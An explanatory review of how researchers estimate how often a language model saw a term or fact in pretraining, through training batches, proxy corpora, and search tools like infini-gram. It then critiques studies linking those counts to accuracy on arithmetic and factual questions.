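# Proxy Corpora and Pretraining Exposure Counts in Studies of Frequency and Accuracy

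## What is an exposure count, and which texts can it be taken from?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers build one in stages, the longest of which is pretraining. During pretraining, the model processes an enormous quantity of text and predicts each token, which is a whole word or a fragment of one, from the tokens before it. An optimisation procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve these predictions. The stored body of text that supplies the tokens is called a corpus. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that they pretrained their openly documented model on up to 5.9 trillion tokens.

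An exposure count is the number of times a model processed an item during training. The item can be a term (the number 24, the name of a town), a pair of terms, or a fact. Researchers can seldom observe this number directly, so they usually use a corpus count instead, which is the number of times the item appears in a stored text. The corpus count is the same whether the model processed all of that text, part of it, or some of it several times. A stored text that isn't the model's own training data is called a proxy corpus.

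Researchers use exposure counts to measure the frequency effect, a statistical link between how often an item appears in training text and how accurately a model handles it. The results can be no more reliable than the counts. A person who knows how to multiply can work out 24 × 18 or 23 × 17 regardless of how many web pages contain the number 24. If a model does much better with common numbers than with rare ones, it may be recalling stored answers (lookup) rather than working them out (computation), and studies of arithmetic test for this. No procedure yields the birthplace of a minor composer, so studies of factual questions assume lookup and measure how accuracy grows with the number of mentions.

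### From the web to the model

*Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data* (2025), an essay by a developer of search tools for pretraining corpora, describes Common Crawl as the source of most pretraining datasets, if not all. Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages, which the essay estimates at about a petabyte of text. Developers then cut the raw text down. *OLMo* (2024), a paper on an earlier model in the Olmo 3 family, lists six steps for its corpus, Dolma: language filtering, quality filtering, content filtering, deduplication, mixing of sources, and tokenization.

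Deduplication means removing exact or near-identical copies of texts. According to *Dolma* (2024), dropping repeated web addresses removed 53.2% of the documents, and dropping identical documents then removed 14.9% of the remainder, leaving about 40% of the original documents. A phrase that appears mostly in copies of one page loses most of its occurrences before training starts.

Next, developers combine the sources into a data mixture, which sets each source's share of the training. They give more weight to sources they think are better, and the weight determines how many epochs, or full passes, a source gets. A source may get less than one epoch or several. WIMBD's *Corpora*, the documentation of a search tool, records that the Pile, an English corpus of 22 sources used by several research models, repeats most of its sources, from one and a half epochs for film subtitles up to three for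 Wikipedia. The Olmo 3 developers made their mixture of 5.9 trillion tokens from a pool of 9 trillion cleaned tokens, and the mixture may leave out some of the pool and repeat other parts.

Last, the training software cuts the mixture into sequences of fixed length and groups these into batches, one for each adjustment of the model. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes models built for research of this kind, which were trained on batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens each. Training can stop before the end of the mixture. For the larger Olmo 3 model, which has 32 billion parameters, it stopped after 5.5 trillion of the 5.93 trillion tokens.

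An invented example shows how these stages change a count. Suppose a corpus has two sources, a web crawl and an encyclopedia. The town of Tarnholt appears 1,000 times in the crawl, mostly in a news story that hundreds of sites copied, and 20 times in the encyclopedia. The town of Quillby appears 400 times in the crawl and 60 times in the encyclopedia. Filtering and deduplication reduce the web mentions to 300 for Tarnholt and 100 for Quillby, but leave the encyclopedia unchanged. The training mixture contains half an epoch of the remaining web text and three epochs of the encyclopedia. For simplicity, the mentions are spread evenly through the mixture. The developers stop the run with a tenth of the mixture unprocessed.

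| Stage | Tarnholt | Quillby |
|---|---|---|
| Raw text | 1,020 | 460 |
| Filtered and deduplicated corpus | 320 | 160 |
| Weighted mixture | 210 | 230 |
| Batches the model processed | 189 | 207 |

Each figure in the mixture row is the sum of the source counts, each multiplied by the number of passes over that source. A researcher who searched the filtered corpus would report that Tarnholt is twice as frequent as Quillby, yet the model processed Quillby more often. The order reverses because the weighting favours topics that encyclopedias cover. If every count had shrunk by the same factor, the towns' relative frequency would not have changed.

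### Sources of a count, from the closest to the most distant

The best source for an exposure count is the training batches in order. Biderman and colleagues publish a script that reproduces every batch used to train the Pythia models. They urge researchers to use it because the Pile contains 334 billion tokens and the models trained on about 300 billion, so roughly a tenth of the corpus was not used in training. The developers also saved 154 intermediate versions of each model. With the batches in order, a researcher can count what a partly trained model had processed and study when in training a frequency effect appears.

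The OLMo models also allow this. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the training batches of two OLMo models and searched about 2 trillion tokens for some 10,000 terms, which took about a day on 900 processors. They computed co-occurrence counts, the number of times two terms appear together within a set span, using the training sequence as the span. This choice is sensible because training often splits a document across sequences, so a count over whole documents includes pairs that the model never processed together.

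When the training batches are unavailable, a researcher can search the released training corpus as a stored text. This is the case for GPT-J, an open model trained on the Pile, whose batches Merullo and colleagues could not obtain. For OLMo they had both kinds of count, and the line of best fit between them had a slope of 0.94, with the whole-document counts somewhat high. The loss of accuracy is small, but it was measured on one corpus and one kind of item, pairs of terms in factual relations.

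"The training corpus" can also refer to more than one dataset. For Olmo 3, the developers released the 9-trillion-token pool, the mixture they trained on, and a 150-billion-token sample for experiments that need less compute. Only the mixture corresponds to the model's weights. A count from the pool includes text that the model never processed and leaves out any repetition of text during training.

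An altered copy of the training corpus is a less direct source for the count. Deduplicating the Pile reduces it from 334 billion tokens to 207 billion. Biderman and colleagues trained a second set of eight models on that copy, so it is the right text to search for those models, although training ran for about one and a half epochs and the models processed roughly half of it twice. The copy lacks the deliberate repeats that were in the training data for the original Pythia models and GPT-J. C4, a filtered web corpus, is an awkward case because the developers who trained the model T5 on it never released it, and the C4 that everyone searches is another group's reconstruction.

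The next option is a different corpus of similar origin. OpenWebText imitates GPT-2's private training data, and RedPajama imitates the data used for the first LLaMA models. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) lists ten corpora with their associated models and adds an asterisk wherever the model did not train on exactly that version. Six of the ten corpora have one. The multilingual model BLOOM has an asterisk because it is paired with OSCAR, a web corpus, although its own training corpus, ROOTS, is known. A researcher studying BLOOM who counts in OSCAR because an index of it exists is using a proxy corpus when a closer text was available.

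For most commercial models, researchers have no closer text than an open corpus. Elazar and colleagues complained in 2023 that the developers of GPT-4 and PaLM-2 disclosed little about the sources, size or contents of their data, and the 2025 essay on training data still treats open corpora as a stand-in for what frontier models trained on. Researchers hope that all developers filter the same web in roughly the same way. Open corpora may well rank common terms by frequency in the same order as the actual training data, but it is much less clear that they do so for rare terms.

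The most indirect source is Wikipedia page views, the number of times readers opened the article on a subject, which some studies of factual questions use. Subjects that people look up tend to be ones they write about, so page views have some value as a measure, and they are easy to collect. But they count visits rather than mentions in a text, and an election or a death can multiply a page's views in a week, possibly long after the model's training data was complete.

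| Model family | Closest source of a count |
|---|---|
| Pythia, OLMo | Training batches, in order |
| GPT-J | The Pile, as a stored text |
| BLOOM | ROOTS, as a stored text |
| GPT-2 | OpenWebText, an imitation |
| First LLaMA models | RedPajama, an imitation |
| Most commercial models | An open corpus of similar origin |

Olmo 3 also belongs near the top of this table, and Ettinger and colleagues name Marin and Apertus as other projects that publish data from different points in development. These are all research efforts, so the models with the best counts are mostly not the ones in wide use.

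Merullo and colleagues tried to estimate exposure counts without using text from the model's own training. They measured how simply a model's internal states encode a relation, such as the one between a singer and a band, and fitted a regression that uses this measure to predict how often the terms appeared in training. The regression also worked on a model trained on a different corpus. Its estimates are approximate. The method requires access to the model's internals, so it could help when a model's weights are public but its training data is not. It can't be used on a model that outsiders can reach only through a company's service.

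### How the search tools count

Most researchers query an index that someone else has built rather than scan trillions of tokens themselves, and two such indexes are in common use. What's In My Big Data (WIMBD), by Elazar and colleagues, uses the search engine Elasticsearch, which keeps an inverted index that lists, for each word, the documents containing it. It therefore most naturally counts the documents that match a word, a phrase or a combination of phrases. A separate component scans a whole corpus to compile statistics such as document lengths and duplicates.

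The original study covered ten corpora and more than 35 terabytes, but outsiders have access to less. In April 2025 the WIMBD team offered keys on request for C4, OpenWebText, RedPajama and Dolma. For legal reasons, it did not offer them for the Pile, which was used to train Pythia and GPT-J and was no longer available for download by October 2023.

The other tool, infini-gram, counts occurrences. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, built it on a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there. Their example is the string "aabaca", whose suffixes in alphabetical order are a, aabaca, abaca, aca, baca and ca. The first four begin with "a", so "a" occurs four times. Because the list is sorted, all the matches for a phrase are next to each other, and the software can count them by finding the first and last, repeatedly halving the range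 it searches. On a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, a count takes less than 20 milliseconds on average, however long or common the phrase.

In June 2026 the public list in infini-gram's *API Endpoint* documentation included the training data of several OLMo 2 models (about 4.6 trillion tokens each), the filtered web corpus DCLM-baseline (4.3 trillion), Dolma 1.7 (2.6 trillion), RedPajama (1.4 trillion), the Pile (383 billion) and C4 (198 billion). The list included no index for Olmo 3. A related tool, infini-gram mini, uses a compressed index to search larger collections. By July 2026 its *API Endpoint* documentation listed the seven Common Crawl releases from January to July 2025, along with DCLM-baseline and the Pile. All of these are indexes of stored text, so they return corpus counts.

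An exposure count depends on how the search tool matches text. Infini-gram mini is case-sensitive and matches strings of characters, so a search for 24 also counts every 2024. The original infini-gram matches whole tokens, so its results for numbers depend on how the tokenizer splits digits. For pairs of terms, it counts only those within 100 tokens of each other, a limit the user can raise to 1,000. If either term has more than 50,000 matches, it estimates the count from a random sample of documents. According to the documentation, the result can then be zero even for a pair as ordinary as "birds" and "oil". WIMBD counts a pair whenever both terms appear anywhere in the same document. Co-occurrence counts for the same pair in the same corpus can therefore measure different things in different studies.

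A corpus's token total depends on how its text is split into tokens. The Pile has 286 billion tokens under the word-splitting rule that WIMBD uses, 334 billion under Pythia's tokenizer and 383 billion under the one in infini-gram's index. A phrase's frequency also varies between corpora. The documentation of the two infini-gram tools uses the same sample query, "University of Washington", which occurs 2,349,754 times in RedPajama and 3,202,538 times in DCLM-baseline. But DCLM-baseline has about three times as many tokens, so the phrase appears 0.7 times per million tokens there, compared with 1.7 in RedPajama.

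## What did the studies of arithmetic count, and what did they find?

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Numerical Reasoning*, tested whether language models do arithmetic more accurately with numbers that are common in their training text. GPT-J correctly gave 432 for 24 × 18 but gave 462 instead of 414 for 23 × 18. Over all second operands from 0 to 99, its accuracy was more than 20 percentage points higher for 24 than for 23, and 24 is more frequent in the Pile. Later work on number frequency mostly builds on this paper.

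### The experiment

The researchers used three open models, GPT-J with 6 billion parameters and two versions of GPT-Neo with 1.3 and 2.7 billion. All three were trained on the Pile, so the researchers needed no proxy corpus. They counted how often each integer of fewer than seven digits appeared, and how often two or three terms appeared together within a window of five words.

They then set the models 11 tasks. Two were addition and multiplication with both operands below 100, which gives 10,000 problems each. Two more used the same problems but replaced the operation with a "#" sign, so that the model had to infer the operation from solved examples. The other seven converted units of time, such as hours into minutes or decades into years, with 100 problems each (79 for minutes into seconds). Each prompt contained 0, 2, 4, 8 or 16 solved examples before the question, and the researchers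 averaged the results over five random choices of examples.

Their main measure is the performance gap. For each number, they took its corpus count and the model's average accuracy on all problems that contain it. They ranked the numbers by count and subtracted the average accuracy of the bottom tenth from that of the top tenth:

Δ(Ω) = Acc(Ω>90%) − Acc(Ω<10%)

Here Ω is the set of numbers with their counts and accuracies. Ω>90% is the most frequent tenth, and Ω<10% is the least frequent tenth. With 100 possible operands, each of these groups has ten numbers. The same formula works for combinations of terms, such as both operands, or one operand and the answer.

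The table compares some of the results for GPT-J with those from an earlier preprint, *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022). Accuracies are percentages and gaps are percentage points. The gap is for single operands in the arithmetic rows and for a number together with its unit in the time rows.

| Task and number of examples | Accuracy, published | Gap, published | Accuracy, preprint | Gap, preprint |
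|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication, 2 | 25.5 | 69.2 | 35.9 | 77.6 |
| Multiplication, 16 | 25.4 | 64.1 | 40.9 | 73.3 |
| Addition, 2 | 80.6 | 29.2 | 88.2 | 16.8 |
| Addition, 16 | 83.9 | 17.9 | 88.6 | 16.4 |
| Minutes to seconds, 16 | 58.4 | 87.5 | 58.4 | 82.7 |
| Decades to years, 2 | 76.5 | 47.4 | 76.5 | 38.8 |
| Decades to years, 8 | 99.6 | 0.0 | 99.6 | 0.0 |

A gap of 69 points is very large for a model that gets only 25.5% of the problems right overall. Accuracy can't fall below zero, so the model must have averaged at least 69% on the ten most frequent operands, which means it averaged at most about 23% on the eighty in the middle. It therefore did well with a few very common numbers and badly with nearly all the others. The gap grew to 83.9 points when the researchers ranked pairs of operands by their co-occurrence count, and to 87.0 when they ranked each operand together with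 the answer.

The size of a gap depends partly on how hard the task is. Converting decades into years only requires adding a zero, and with eight examples GPT-J got 99.6% of these problems right. Even if every error had fallen in the least frequent tenth, the gap could not have exceeded 4 points. Low accuracy also limits the gap. With no examples, GPT-J got 2.6% of the multiplications right, so its gap of 13.2 points was half of the largest possible. The GPT-Neo models show a weaker frequency effect than GPT-J, but they also get fewer answers right, which leaves less room for a gap.

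Razeghi and colleagues report that the gap tends to grow as they add examples to the prompt. This holds for most of the time-unit conversions. In plain addition and multiplication, the gap rises sharply between zero and two examples but is smaller at sixteen than at two, so the trend is less general than they suggest.

They also checked whether the model had simply memorised whole problems. They treated combinations of two operands and an answer with accuracy above 85% as probably memorised, removed them, and found that accuracy on the rest still rose strongly with frequency. This is some evidence that the model wasn't only recalling whole problems. But the filter is rough, because it selects problems by accuracy, which is what they were trying to explain. It could also remove an easy product that the model computed correctly every time without having memorised it.

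### What the count leaves out

The two versions of the paper count numbers differently. The preprint splits the text at white space, while the published version uses a slightly modified tokenizer from spaCy, a language-processing library. The invented sentence "Tickets cost $24, so 18 people (aged 20-24) paid 24×18=432 dollars" contains the number 24 three times. A count that splits only at white space misses all three, as well as the multiplication, because each 24 is attached to other characters.

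A tokenizer like spaCy's detaches currency signs, brackets and closing punctuation, so it counts at least the number in the price. It may or may not split an equation written without spaces, depending on its rules for symbols between digits, and such strings are common in formulas and computer code. Neither method counts the number when it is written as "twenty-four".

Both methods also count many numbers that are unrelated to arithmetic. The 24 in "24 December" counts as much as the 24 in a multiplication table. A five-word window is just wide enough for "24 times 18 is 432", but it misses the same fact when it is stated in more words, and it includes "18 to 24 years". So a co-occurrence count for two operands is only a loose measure of how often the model processed their product.

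The model's tokenizer further complicates these counts. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, point out that Llama 3 represents whole numbers of up to three digits as one token, while Qwen models split every number into single digits. For a Qwen model, 24 is a "2" followed by a "4", and those same tokens appear in 240 and 1924. A count of the standalone number 24 therefore doesn't measure how often the model sees the units it processes. The *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026), which documents software for testing models on invented facts, lists both tokenization and training frequency as influences on numerical answers that must be controlled for. It cites work by Singh and Strouse in which a leading model's arithmetic errors varied with how its tokenizer split the numbers.

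These errors probably matter little for single numbers. Razeghi and colleagues drew their operands from the 200 most frequent numbers in the Pile, and even the "rare" ones occur millions of times. If a tokenizer misses 50,000 of a number's 10 million occurrences, the number almost certainly keeps its place in the ranking. Uneven losses are more of a worry because they can change the order. A white-space count misses the 24 in "24/7" and "24-hour" and the 99 in prices, but 83 has few such uses. Even then, the accuracy gap between the top and bottom groups changes only if a number enters or leaves one of them.

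The two versions of the paper provide a rough test of this. The preprint and the published paper report accuracies that are identical to the decimal for all seven time conversions, which suggests that the researchers kept the model's answers and replaced only the counts. With the new counts, the gaps for a number with its unit changed by less than 11 points, and for years into months they did not change at all. The gaps that also involve the answer were less stable. For decades into years with two examples, the gap fell from 43.1 points to 20.0.

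That pattern makes sense because combinations occur far less often than single numbers. On the researchers' plots, counts of a number near the word "decade" range from thousands to hundreds of thousands. Also, with only 100 problems in a task, moving one number into or out of a group of ten can change the gap by up to 10 points. In most of these tasks, a large gap remains after a change of tokenizer, but the exact size of a gap for a combination of terms isn't very reliable.

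The addition and multiplication results cannot be compared in the same way. Between the two versions, the researchers extended the second operand's range from 1–50 to all numbers below 100, doubled the number of problems, and began counting a number in either position. Any of these changes could have affected the gap.

### Common numbers are also easy numbers

The main rival explanation is that small numbers are both more common than large ones and easier to multiply. The ten most frequent numbers below 100 are very likely mostly single digits. If so, the performance gap is largely between problems like 3 × 47 and problems like 87 × 47. A model that had learned a real procedure but had a small chance of error at each step would do worse on the second kind, which takes more steps, even if frequency had no effect on accuracy.

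There is good evidence that a problem's difficulty affects accuracy. Bolton and colleagues tested five small models on 16,991 multiplications, including all 8,100 products of two two-digit numbers. They sorted the problems by how many columns carry a digit into the next in long multiplication. 40 × 22 has no carries and 99 × 55 has three. Accuracy fell steadily as carries increased, but too few of the largest problems lacked carries for a comparison. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) proposes a simple measure of difficulty, the "arithmetic load", which is the total number of digits multiplied by the number of non-zero digits. For example, 47 × 23 has a load of 16 and 40 × 20 has a load of 8. Arithmetic load predicts errors nearly as well as measures that count the carries.

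The second example also shows that round numbers are a problem, because trailing zeros make a product easier to compute and people write round numbers more often. Frequency varies among other final digits too. Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) note in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* that numbers ending in 5 are more common than numbers ending in 7 in both the Pile and Dolma.

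GPT-J's results also fit the rival explanation. Its multiplication accuracy fell from 35.9% in the preprint to 25.5% in the published paper, which added second operands above 50. Larger operands are both harder and rarer, and either would explain the drop equally well. The study's design doesn't separate the two.

Some of the results are harder to explain by size. The model did much better with 24 than with 23, although both have two digits, neither is round, and 24 has the larger last digit. This is weak evidence, because it is a single pair that the researchers chose as an illustration, and 24 differs from 23 in being even and having many divisors. In the time conversions, frequency is also less closely tied to size, because the relevant count is of a number together with a unit. Ninety minutes, for example, is a common duration, unlike 17 minutes. But common durations are often round numbers,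 so roundness replaces size as a confounder.

Razeghi and colleagues report no analysis that holds size or roundness fixed, though they could have done one with their data. The simplest version would keep only two-digit operands that don't end in 0 or 5, group the problems by number of carries, and check whether accuracy still rises with the count within each group. In *Snoopy*, Razeghi, Mekala and colleagues (2022) also built a website that plots accuracy against frequency in the Pile for any list of terms a user uploads, including the numbers from this experiment.

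The closest to a controlled study is *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026), which re-examined GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark with 50 variants of each of 100 school word problems, made by changing the names and numbers. The benchmark's creators had attributed models' lower scores on the variants to weak reasoning. Długosz and colleagues retested 20 open models and found a statistically significant change in only 8. Because the variants contain larger numbers than the originals, they also adjusted for number size, which they measured by adding up the base-10 logarithms of all the numbers in a problem. The total is about 2.6 for a problem with 24 and 18, and about 4.6 for one with 240 and 180. This adjustment accounted for half of the remaining significant changes.

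So number size can produce an apparent failure of reasoning, at least in these models, but the study doesn't separate size from frequency. Długosz and colleagues deliberately used a measure that combines the two explanations. They chose the logarithm partly because larger numbers have more digits for a tokenizer to split, and partly because they expect larger numbers to be rarer in training data.

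The effects of frequency and number size may be difficult to separate in principle as well as in practice. People also find arithmetic harder with larger numbers, which psychologists call the problem-size effect. *A Rule-Based Computational Model of Cognitive Arithmetic* (2017) describes a simulation in which this effect arises because learners meet small numbers more often while memorising multiplication tables. If something similar happens in language models, frequency is one of the reasons small numbers are easy, and a statistical control for size would remove part of the frequency effect. Comparing numbers of similar size but different frequency avoids this, though it leaves fewer numbers to compare.

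### What the authors claim

Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim and say they may not have eliminated all confounders. They also consider whether the model can multiply but represents rare numbers too poorly to apply its procedure to them. They doubt this because the model has processed even the rarest operand millions of times. They add that even if it were true, a model that can't identify numbers would lack numerical reasoning.

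Later evidence makes that doubt less convincing. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, examined number embeddings, the lists of values with which a model represents each number token. They recovered the correct number from these lists with almost perfect accuracy. The small remaining imprecision still explained a large part of the models' errors in elementary arithmetic, and correcting the embeddings reduced those errors. A number can evidently occur millions of times without the model representing it precisely enough to calculate with. Whether rarer numbers have less precise embeddings is a separate question, and the answer would help show how frequency could affect accuracy.

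The authors also conclude that a gap of zero is probably not sufficient to show that a model reasons, although it may be necessary. It is clearly not sufficient, because a model that had stored all 10,000 products would have no gap, and neither would a model that got every problem wrong. The claim that it may be necessary is more doubtful. A person who multiplies on paper makes more mistakes with 87 × 94 than with 3 × 4, but is calculating in both cases. A positive gap is therefore weak evidence of lookup unless the problems in the two groups are equally hard.

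### Newer models

These results are for models from 2021. In the closest replication, Biderman and colleagues studied the Pythia models, which are only about two years newer. They found that the gap for multiplication widens during training and that the link with frequency emerges only in the larger models.

Papers from 2026 still cite number frequency as a cause of arithmetic errors. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the distribution of numbers in training data among its structural causes, and even states that accuracy follows the frequency of the operands far more closely than it follows the size of the model. For this it relies on a work from 2023. Newer measurements exist, but they measure something other than the accuracy of sums against counted operands:

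- Lovering and colleagues tested whether models assign sensible probabilities. Told that someone draws a marble blindly from 98 blue and 99 red ones, GPT-4o gave red a probability of 99.7%, when the right figure is 50.2%. The frequency of the numbers in the question affected such errors. The researchers counted in Dolma, which is a proxy corpus for the models they tested.
- *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise* (2026) compares the frequency of numbers with how much their internal representations vary in three models, one of them Llama 3 8B. The rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how far two lists agree in order, was between 0.83 and 0.85. The paper itself notes that the frequent numbers are mostly small.
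- *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) covers text-embedding models, which convert passages into lists of values for search. It reports no consistent advantage for frequent numbers. But the study inferred frequency from the length of each number's embedding vector and compared the top half with the bottom half, which is a much blunter contrast than the top and bottom tenths.

In the third result, the frequent numbers include large ones like 1800 and 2000, presumably because they are years. This separates frequency from size, and the advantage disappears. It would be a mistake to rely on this result, because the models are used for a different task and nobody counted anything in a corpus.

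None of these studies shows whether the gap in arithmetic persists in current models. It can't be large in any model that gets nearly every two-digit product right, for the same reason that GPT-J had no gap in converting decades. Small models still make enough errors that the gap could be large. In tests by Bolton and colleagues, Gemma 4 E2B solved only 40% of the two-digit multiplications, and Qwen3.5-2B solved 66.6% of the problems with operands of one or two digits. Bolton and colleagues did not count how often the operands occur in training text, and an outsider would have to use a proxy corpus to do so for Qwen, Llama and Gemma. The Olmo models would allow a direct test that controls both the counts and the difficulty of the problems.

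## What did the studies of factual questions count, and what did they find?

Facts are harder to count than numbers because people can word the same fact in many ways. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023) counted the documents that mention both a question's subject and its answer. Many later studies count in a similar way.

### From a question to a count

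Kandpal and colleagues give the example of a question asking which city Dante was born in, with Florence, City of Florence and Italy as accepted answers. The first step is entity linking, in which software matches mentions in a text to entries in a knowledge base. A linker should give "Dante" and "Dante Alighieri" the same identifier, and should distinguish the city of Florence from a woman named Florence. The researchers ran a linker called DBpedia Spotlight over 2.1 terabytes of text, which took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. The text included the Pile and the English part of ROOTS, the training data for the main models they tested. For each entity, they stored a list of the documents that mention it.

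They then ran the linker on two public collections of questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. The answer entity is the one that appears most often among the accepted answers, here Florence. The question entity is the entity in the question that shares the most documents with the answer entity, and here Dante is the only candidate. The relevant document count is the number of documents the two entities share. If Dante's list held documents 5, 12, 40 and 77, and Florence's held 12, 31 and 77, the count would be two.

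The rule for choosing the question entity works less well when a question names several things. For example, the answer to "Which New York building did William Van Alen design?" is the Chrysler Building. If the linker recognises both the architect and New York, the rule will almost certainly select New York, because many more documents mention the building with its city than with its architect. The count then measures how often people write about the building's location, although the question is about the building's architect.

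### Questions with no matches

Kandpal and colleagues dropped every question with a relevant document count of zero because they thought a linking error was the likely cause. That is a reasonable guess when the corpus is hundreds of gigabytes, but the rule also excludes the rarest facts. Some of the dropped questions probably concerned facts that the model was never trained on. Accuracy on those questions would have measured how often a model is right with no exposure to a fact, which is the natural baseline for its accuracy on facts with a few documents.

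The rule also catches only complete failures by the linker. Suppose 3,000 documents mention a singer and her birthplace, but most use a stage name the linker doesn't know, so it finds only three. The study keeps the question but treats the fact as rare. The model will probably answer correctly, which raises accuracy in the lowest-frequency group and makes the frequency effect look weaker than it is.

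Filters like this can remove most of a dataset. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, used the same linker on the Pile and also dropped zero counts. They required the linker to find both the entity and the name used in the question, which left only 4,284 of their 30,560 test items. Any finding about rare items then depends on the ones the linker happened to find.

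### How often does a shared document state the fact?

To check their method, Kandpal and colleagues sampled 300 TriviaQA questions and, for each, read one randomly chosen document that the method had counted as relevant. Of these documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question, 27% contained some relevant information but not enough, and 40% contained nothing useful. The researchers add the first two figures to report a precision of about 60%. The 33% figure is more appropriate for counting exposure to the fact itself, and it suggests that if a question has ten documents counted as relevant, perhaps three state the answer.

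Co-occurrence is a worse stand-in for the stated fact than the literature tends to imply. A long web document can mention both Dante and Florence for unrelated reasons. Merullo and colleagues call co-occurrence a quite accurate stand-in, citing a 2018 paper by Elsahar and colleagues that Kandpal and colleagues also cite in support of their method.

The fraction of shared documents that state the fact probably varies with how common the fact is. A country and its capital appear together in news, travel and sports pages that never mention which city is the capital. A minor composer and his birthplace may appear together only in biographies. The counts would then exaggerate exposure to common facts more than to rare ones. If the fraction were a third at every level of frequency, the error would matter little, because dividing every count by three leaves their order unchanged. The audit reports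 only a single average, so it can't show whether the fraction varies.

The audit also doesn't cover documents that the linker missed. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (*LMEnt*, 2025) searched for mentions much more thoroughly. They annotated English Wikipedia and trained small models on it, so their counts come from the models' own training data. In their example, an article about the quarterback Josh Allen refers to his team as "Buffalo Bills", "Buffalo" and "the team", but also uses "Buffalo" to mean the city. To find mentions, they combined Wikipedia's hyperlinks, a newer entity linker, and coreference resolution, which works out what a pronoun or description refers to.

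The three methods together found 400 million mentions. Hyperlinks supplied 115 million and the linker 203 million, with some overlap, so at least 82 million came from coreference resolution alone. A pipeline with only a linker would miss all of those. The loss matters more for counts within training sequences than for counts of whole documents. A document that uses "the team" or a pronoun has usually given the name already, but the name can be in an earlier training sequence.

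Searching for names as strings, as WIMBD and infini-gram do, is even less reliable. When Gottesman and colleagues retrieved more and more text for an entity, the precision of their own index stayed above 97%, while that of string search fell as low as 27%. These figures are for Wikipedia, where editors' hyperlinks resolve many ambiguities that would remain in ordinary web text. Gottesman and colleagues also found that models learn a fact better when the training text names the entities explicitly, so the mentions that a linker misses may matter least to the model.

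Entity linking also adds up mentions under all of an entity's names, as if a model that learned a fact under one name could recall it under any other. Nishida and colleagues tested this by changing only the name in a question. Pythia-12B, the largest Pythia model, correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ but answered "actor" for Jack Back, his pseudonym. In a preliminary test, 23.7% of such question pairs had one right and one wrong answer.

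They then compared the count for the whole entity with the count for the particular name. When a question used the title of the entity's Wikipedia article, the entity count still predicted accuracy after they controlled for the name count, but the name count added almost nothing after they controlled for the entity count. Adding up the counts for an entity's names is therefore sensible for most question sets, because they use the usual name. For nicknames and abbreviations, both counts generally helped predict accuracy.

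### How accuracy rises with the count

Kandpal and colleagues tested the GPT-Neo family, which ranges from 125 million to 20 billion parameters and includes GPT-J, and the BLOOM family, which ranges from 560 million to 176 billion. Each prompt contained four solved examples, and an answer had to match an accepted one exactly. On TriviaQA, the accuracy of the largest BLOOM model rose from 25% to above 55% as the number of relevant documents increased from 10 to 10,000, a gain of roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase. The other models, including GPT-3, also did better on facts with more relevant documents, though the researchers had to estimate the counts for GPT-3 from another corpus. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest BLOOM model was over four times as accurate as the smallest.

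They also tried simpler counts, of documents that mention only the question entity or only the answer entity. Both counts correlate with accuracy over all questions, but neither does among questions whose two entities share fewer than five documents. The explanation is that famous entities share documents with other entities more often, so a count of one entity roughly tracks the count of the pair. Florence appears in a vast number of documents, but that doesn't help a model name the birthplace of an engraver whom few documents mention. Models get few of the questions with under five shared documents right, though, so a weak correlation among them would be hard to detect.

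Merullo and colleagues found the same ordering for a different outcome, how reliably they could change a model's answer by editing a simple internal encoding of the relation. That reliability correlated at 0.82 with how often a relation's subject-object pairs co-occurred, 0.66 with how often the subjects appeared, and 0.59 with how often the objects appeared.

Kandpal and colleagues describe the correlation between accuracy and the relevant document count as strong, but Nishida and colleagues report correlations of only 0.15 to 0.22 between accuracy and the entity count in their full set of questions. Nishida and colleagues counted only the subject of each question, which accounts for some of the difference, but most of it may come from averaging. Suppose that four equally large groups of questions have 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 relevant documents, and that a model gets 25%, 35%, 45% and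 55% of them right. The correlation between the logarithm of the count and accuracy is exactly 1 for the four group averages, but only 0.23 for the individual questions, each of which is either right or wrong. Frequency can therefore have a large effect on average accuracy and still predict poorly whether a model knows a particular fact.

### The quadrillion and the quintillion

For questions in Natural Questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rises almost in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of parameters (R² = 0.98). Kandpal and colleagues extended the line to estimate how large a model would have to be to do well on rare facts. In both the preprint and the ICML proceedings, the introduction gives one quadrillion parameters (10¹⁵), but the section on scaling gives more than one quintillion (10¹⁸) for matching humans or a strong trained system. The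 second figure is the better one to cite, if either is cited, because it appears with the analysis.

Neither deserves much weight, because a quintillion parameters is more than five million times the size of the largest BLOOM model, which has 176 billion. The line also describes only one family of models with one training recipe. On PopQA, a set of questions about more and less popular entities, Gottesman and colleagues report 13.9% accuracy for an OLMo 2 model with 1 billion parameters and 8.7% for a Pythia model with 1.4 billion. The OLMo 2 model is smaller but was trained on more than ten times as much text.

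### Is the link causal?

Questions about rare facts might be harder in themselves. To test this, Kandpal and colleagues took questions in Natural Questions that five people had answered and scored one person's answer against the other four. Human accuracy was highest on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models' trend. Because these people had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, their scores show that the questions about rare facts are clear and the answers are easy to find on the page, but they don't show that the facts are easy to remember.

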